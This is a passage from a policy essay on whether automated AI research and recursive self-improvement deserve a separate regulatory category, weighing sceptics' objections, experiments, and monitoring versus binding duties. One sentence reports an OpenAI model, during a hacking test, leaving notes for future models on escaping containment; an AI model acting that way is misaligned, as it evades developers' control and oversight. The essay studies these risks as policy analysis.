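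Regulators could name the companies covered more easily than they could in finance, because there are so few frontier developers. But the MetLife case suggests that a government would have to explain why each company was dangerous and what the designation would cost. A list would also miss a small developer that reached the frontier by renting another company's agents, much as the rules for banks and brokers missed Archegos.

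## Objections that a separate category would be speculative, overbroad or self-serving

Critics would still object to a rule modelled on bank capital requirements. Some think the danger is speculative, some expect any rule to catch useful research, and some suspect AI companies of promoting the idea because it benefits them. An argument against restricting automated AI research may be weaker against monitoring it, so it matters what kind of category each critic opposes.

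### Little evidence of the danger

Automated AI research has not caused a catastrophe so far, and the warning signs are ambiguous. Fist and colleagues mention a report that an OpenAI model, during a test of its hacking abilities, left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's containment. They add that the contents of these notes are still unclear.

The best-known sceptics are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments should focus on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence could make things much worse. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, their argument implies that anything governments do now to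 prepare for superintelligence will prove to have been aimed at the wrong target.

The essay describes what Narayanan and Kapoor see as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. This weakens it as an objection to a catastrophic risk category, which is meant for outcomes much worse than the median.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan say a law needs a stronger justification if it restricts an activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A limit on automated AI research would be precautionary. Whether it burdened people who are not directly responsible would depend on the danger. A developer is not directly responsible when a stranger uses its model to make a virus, but it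 is responsible if it loses control of its own research agents. A limit passed as an ordinary statute would not bypass the normal process of government.

The sceptics also have experimental evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the papers graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference, and gave it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

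The agents did all the engineering without help, and they proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats and carried on. Each agent finished with more than half its model-use budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. A second model running in different software failed in nearly all the same ways, so the setup probably didn't cause the failures. But the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and companies have since released stronger models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with some of them.

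*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) offers an explanation for this kind of failure. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check, which doesn't teach them to choose a good question. Agents that are copies of one model may also converge on the same ideas. This explanation fits the experiment, but a computer can also check a good deal of AI research, and nobody knows how far progress on that part alone can go.

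Estimates also differ on how much stronger the self-improvement loop would have to be to sustain itself. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the threshold at five to ten times its current strength. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, about 1.7 times would be enough. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In late September he saw no signs of acceleration, but less than six weeks later METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

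### Preparing before the evidence is complete

The usual reply to the sceptics is that waiting for proof is also risky. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal posted on the website of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that governments should build the capacity to respond to a broad range of scenarios. It assumes a real possibility, within ten years, of AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. It also assumes deep uncertainty about what such AI could do and which safeguards would work. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the first assumption, but the second is close to their own reason for making it a policy goal to reduce uncertainty.

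Fist and colleagues look for policies that would be worth having even if the danger proves small. Such policies would:

- concentrate on serious and irreversible harms
- barely slow the spread of existing AI
- have other benefits
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating powers that officials are likely to misuse

They also worry about what an unprepared government would do under public pressure, such as imposing broad bans on new data centres. A sceptic who fears bad law should therefore have some interest in preparing better law early.

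Evidence may also be hard to recognize. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that automation could speed up AI progress dramatically without most of the public or most policymakers noticing, especially in the early stages. Commentators would see another set of improved models and conclude that the predictions had been hype.

The most significant concession comes from Narayanan, a leading sceptic of the intelligence explosion, who supports regulating one form of automated AI research. In a September 2026 note, he argued that delegating tasks to AI is a long way from automating the whole process, and that even full automation need not mean faster progress. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. He thinks this bottleneck is good because it gives people enough points of contact to stay in control. A fully closed loop could remove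 it, and he wrote that such a process was arguably a more important and tractable target for regulation than computing or harm thresholds. His reason for regulating it does not depend on a forecast of how fast AI will progress.

### Monitoring and binding duties

**Monitoring duties** require a company to keep records, report on its research and let in outside assessors. **Binding duties** limit the research itself, for example by requiring extra safeguards before agents take over more of it, or by making the company wait. The law can make both compulsory, but binding duties need much better evidence because a mistake does more harm.

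An example with invented figures shows how much better. Suppose automated AI research will cause a loss of 100 units if the danger is real. Restricting the research now costs 10 units and prevents that loss. Monitoring costs 0.5 units and, if the danger is real, has an 80% chance of giving enough warning to impose the same restriction. The table shows the expected benefit of each policy compared with doing nothing.

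| Chance that the danger is real | Restrict now | Monitor, and restrict on warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9 | +0.2 |
| 5% | −5 | +3.1 |
| 20% | +10 | +13.9 |
| 50% | +40 | +35.5 |

Monitoring is worthwhile once the chance of an explosion exceeds about 0.7%, and it is better than an immediate restriction until that chance reaches about 34%. If monitoring gave timely warning only half the time, restriction would become the better choice at about 17%. The example ignores false alarms, so it overstates the case for monitoring. Still, a person can consistently support monitoring while thinking an explosion unlikely. If the warning might come too late, anyone who thinks an explosion fairly likely will want restrictions now.

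The evidence needed to justify a binding duty depends on the duty's purpose. A limit on speed would need evidence of sustained acceleration across several companies and model generations, which METR's study of Anthropic cannot provide on its own. The evidence should also cover open-ended work. The sceptics would lose their best experimental result if human authors began to accept the agents' papers in a larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' test.

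A duty to keep people involved in the research could rest on different evidence. Auditors might find that nobody at a company could explain how its newest model was developed, or investigators might trace a serious fault through several generations of models. One well-documented case might be enough, because the duty would address a failure that had already happened and would not depend on predicting the pace of progress.

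Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology doubts that even a monitoring requirement would work yet. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law and finds that self-improvement is its "spine", although the field has no agreed way to measure it. She argues that a duty to monitor something nobody can define cannot bind anyone until a measure exists. She points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

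Khan's objection is very strong against a duty to report "progress towards self-improvement", but weaker against a duty to report how a company divides its computing power, which research decisions its AI agents make, and what has gone wrong. Khan herself thinks Congress could set up transparency rules faster than any other part of the proposal, because companies' safety frameworks, California's law and the EU's Code already provide templates. A regulator would still need agreed measures before it could compare companies or attach penalties to a number.

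### Research that a broad rule would catch

A rule that covered every use of AI to improve AI would reach far beyond the frontier companies. Saponati's *research loops* describes a solo project in which coding agents run machine-learning experiments and keep notes for the next round. ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026), part of an academic workshop on recursive self-improvement, included two talks, one of them on whether agents could automate post-training, the stage after a model's initial training. The rule would also have covered the sceptics' own experiment, in which agents did AI research for six days with open web access.

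Safety research would suffer too. Anthropic's models were working on a safety problem in the contest where they outperformed two human researchers. A ban on agents that form and test their own hypotheses would have stopped that work, but exempting anything labelled safety research would give companies a reason to apply that label to other research.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that narrow controls would expand. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading will have to restrict open-weight models, then license developers, and perhaps eventually control what researchers may publish. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where the restrictions would stop. Their main precedent is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed built-in access for officials and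 opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The encryption case and the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software are good warnings about regulating dual-use tools. But the same essay also shows that an overbroad bill can be narrowed rather than abandoned. In 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime.

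Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought that enforcing red lines would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. That is plausible if the rule covers anyone with a computer, but much less so if it covers a handful of companies whose AI agents already leave detailed logs.

Even a well-drafted rule would have drawbacks if it slowed the covered companies. Delays in frontier AI could postpone useful medicines, and foreign rivals would not have to wait. Kapoor and Narayanan say that adversaries can match frontier abilities within months, so a restriction in one country might provide little extra time. Monitoring avoids most of these drawbacks, though published reports could still help competitors. A company could give the sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, as Khan recommends for heavily redacted reports.

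### What a narrow rule would miss

Legislators could limit the category by company size and activity. For example, a law could apply only to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on developing AI, and only when AI agents choose, run or judge experiments meant to improve a frontier model. This would exempt Saponati's project, university papers and Kirgis and colleagues' $3,000 runs, as well as compilers and coding assistants that only write what a programmer asks for.

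The size limit would miss a small developer that rented powerful agents and found a much cheaper training method, as well as people who use open-weight models. Khan makes a related point about incident reporting, which depends on the developer being able to see how people use its model. The developer can't do this once the weights are public, so open models are exempt in practice, even though no one decided to exempt them. These gaps are tolerable while only a few companies can automate frontier research, but they will widen as open models improve.

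A company could also get round the activity limit. If the law applied only when agents chose the experiments, the company could have an employee approve each choice with a click and then say that a person had decided. A regulator would have to check how often employees rejected the agents' suggestions and whether they could explain the ones they accepted.

Safety research needs a partial exemption. A regulator could require companies to report their automated safety research along with everything else, but apply any limit only to capabilities work. It would then at least see whether the amount of work labelled safety research jumped in the month a limit took effect.

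### Advertising, present harms and smaller rivals

The third objection is that AI companies benefit from the discussion. Salvaggio wrote just before Anthropic's stock-market listing, for which the company sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and described the intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom. A company is easier to sell to investors if its product may soon improve itself. Sceptics interviewed by Field and colleagues also thought that depending on investors encouraged frontier companies to exaggerate.

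According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. But the 81-page system card does not mention this.

Khan is more concerned that talk of self-improvement turns AI from a consumer protection and competition issue into a national security issue, in which the government needs the leading companies as partners. OpenAI's proposal defines safety in terms of catastrophe and leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud, job losses and other consumer harms. Khan calls this defensible, because catastrophes are the worst outcomes, but also convenient, because the omitted harms are the ones that create continuing compliance costs for a company with products to sell.

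A legislature could pass both a law on automated AI research and a privacy law, although its time is limited. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against aggressive safety laws does not extend to laws on present harms. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on frontier safety, and Khan warns that this could happen years before the federal replacement works. Congress could avoid that gap by leaving state laws in force until the federal measures exist.

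Khan also compares audits and compulsory testing to a "tollbooth" that a start-up must pass on its way to the frontier. If an assessment cost $5 million a year, it would take 5% of a company's budget of $100 million but 0.05% of a budget of $10 billion. A government could pay for the assessments or charge developers in proportion to their spending. It could also carry out the assessments itself, which Khan thinks might be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry for roughly five frontier developers.

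Khan's most serious warning is about how self-improvement would be measured. OpenAI wants a federal body to develop the measure with the companies, using data they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, even if the law looks neutral. Industry experts will have to contribute because few other people have the knowledge, but officials can publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision.

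### Motive and truth

A speaker's motive is a reason to discount what they say. If a company would predict self-improving AI whether or not it was coming, its prediction is not evidence either way, and other evidence has to settle the question. Kapoor and Narayanan apply this standard to their opponents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter named after their essay, they analysed Google's claim in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system for about $900. They and three colleagues called Google's account "effectively a press release" because it left out the full instructions, the code and the logs. But they thought it would be a mistake to dismiss all such demonstrations as puffery, and accepted this one as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods.

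Many people with no product to sell share the concern. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". In interviews by Field and colleagues, 20 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks. Of those 20, at least 13 did not work at frontier companies, and at least four were academics.

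Academics have incentives too. Interviewees said that universities reward scepticism, and one feared that a researcher who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion would be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that Kapoor and Narayanan are known for one side of the debate and that this could influence their work. They recruited collaborators who did not all share their views, and hope to include committed opponents in future tests.

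A company may also have an incentive to exaggerate its progress to attract investors, and an opposing one to understate it, because admitting that it has crossed a safety threshold may bring new duties. Brinsa reports that METR thought Anthropic's August report would have been more informative if it had put the speed-up at roughly twofold instead of below twofold. A company interested only in advertising would have claimed the doubling. In May, METR had also found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Outside assessment is useful against both exaggeration and understatement.

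Commitments that burden the companies, such as OpenAI's extra monitoring and Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research, are better evidence of sincerity than warnings. The companies' proposals for legislation are less clear evidence. OpenAI supports compulsory testing before release, but Khan points out that the government could not block a model that did badly, and that a developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline. In June, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse deployments that failed its tests. By October, its draft bill required the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Even a duty that costs a company money can serve its interests if it costs smaller rivals proportionally more.

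### How far each objection reaches

The objection that the danger is speculative comes first in this ranking, because good drafting cannot answer it when the law restricts research.

| Objection | Against any category | Against a binding category | Against a badly drafted category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | Weak, since monitoring would reduce the uncertainty | Strong on present evidence, especially for limits on speed | Strong if the law relies on a measure that does not exist |
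| Overbroad | Weak if the law covers few companies and activities | Moderate, because lost progress and foreign rivals remain | Strong |
| Self-serving | Weak, apart from the competition for legislators' time | Moderate if compliance costs protect large companies | Strong if companies control the measure or the assessors |

The relative weight of these objections could change. A few clear failures of human oversight would weaken the objection that the category is speculative within months. Overbreadth would matter more if open models could do frontier research cheaply. A law limited to the largest companies would then miss much of the danger, and a law that covered everyone else would require the surveillance its critics fear.
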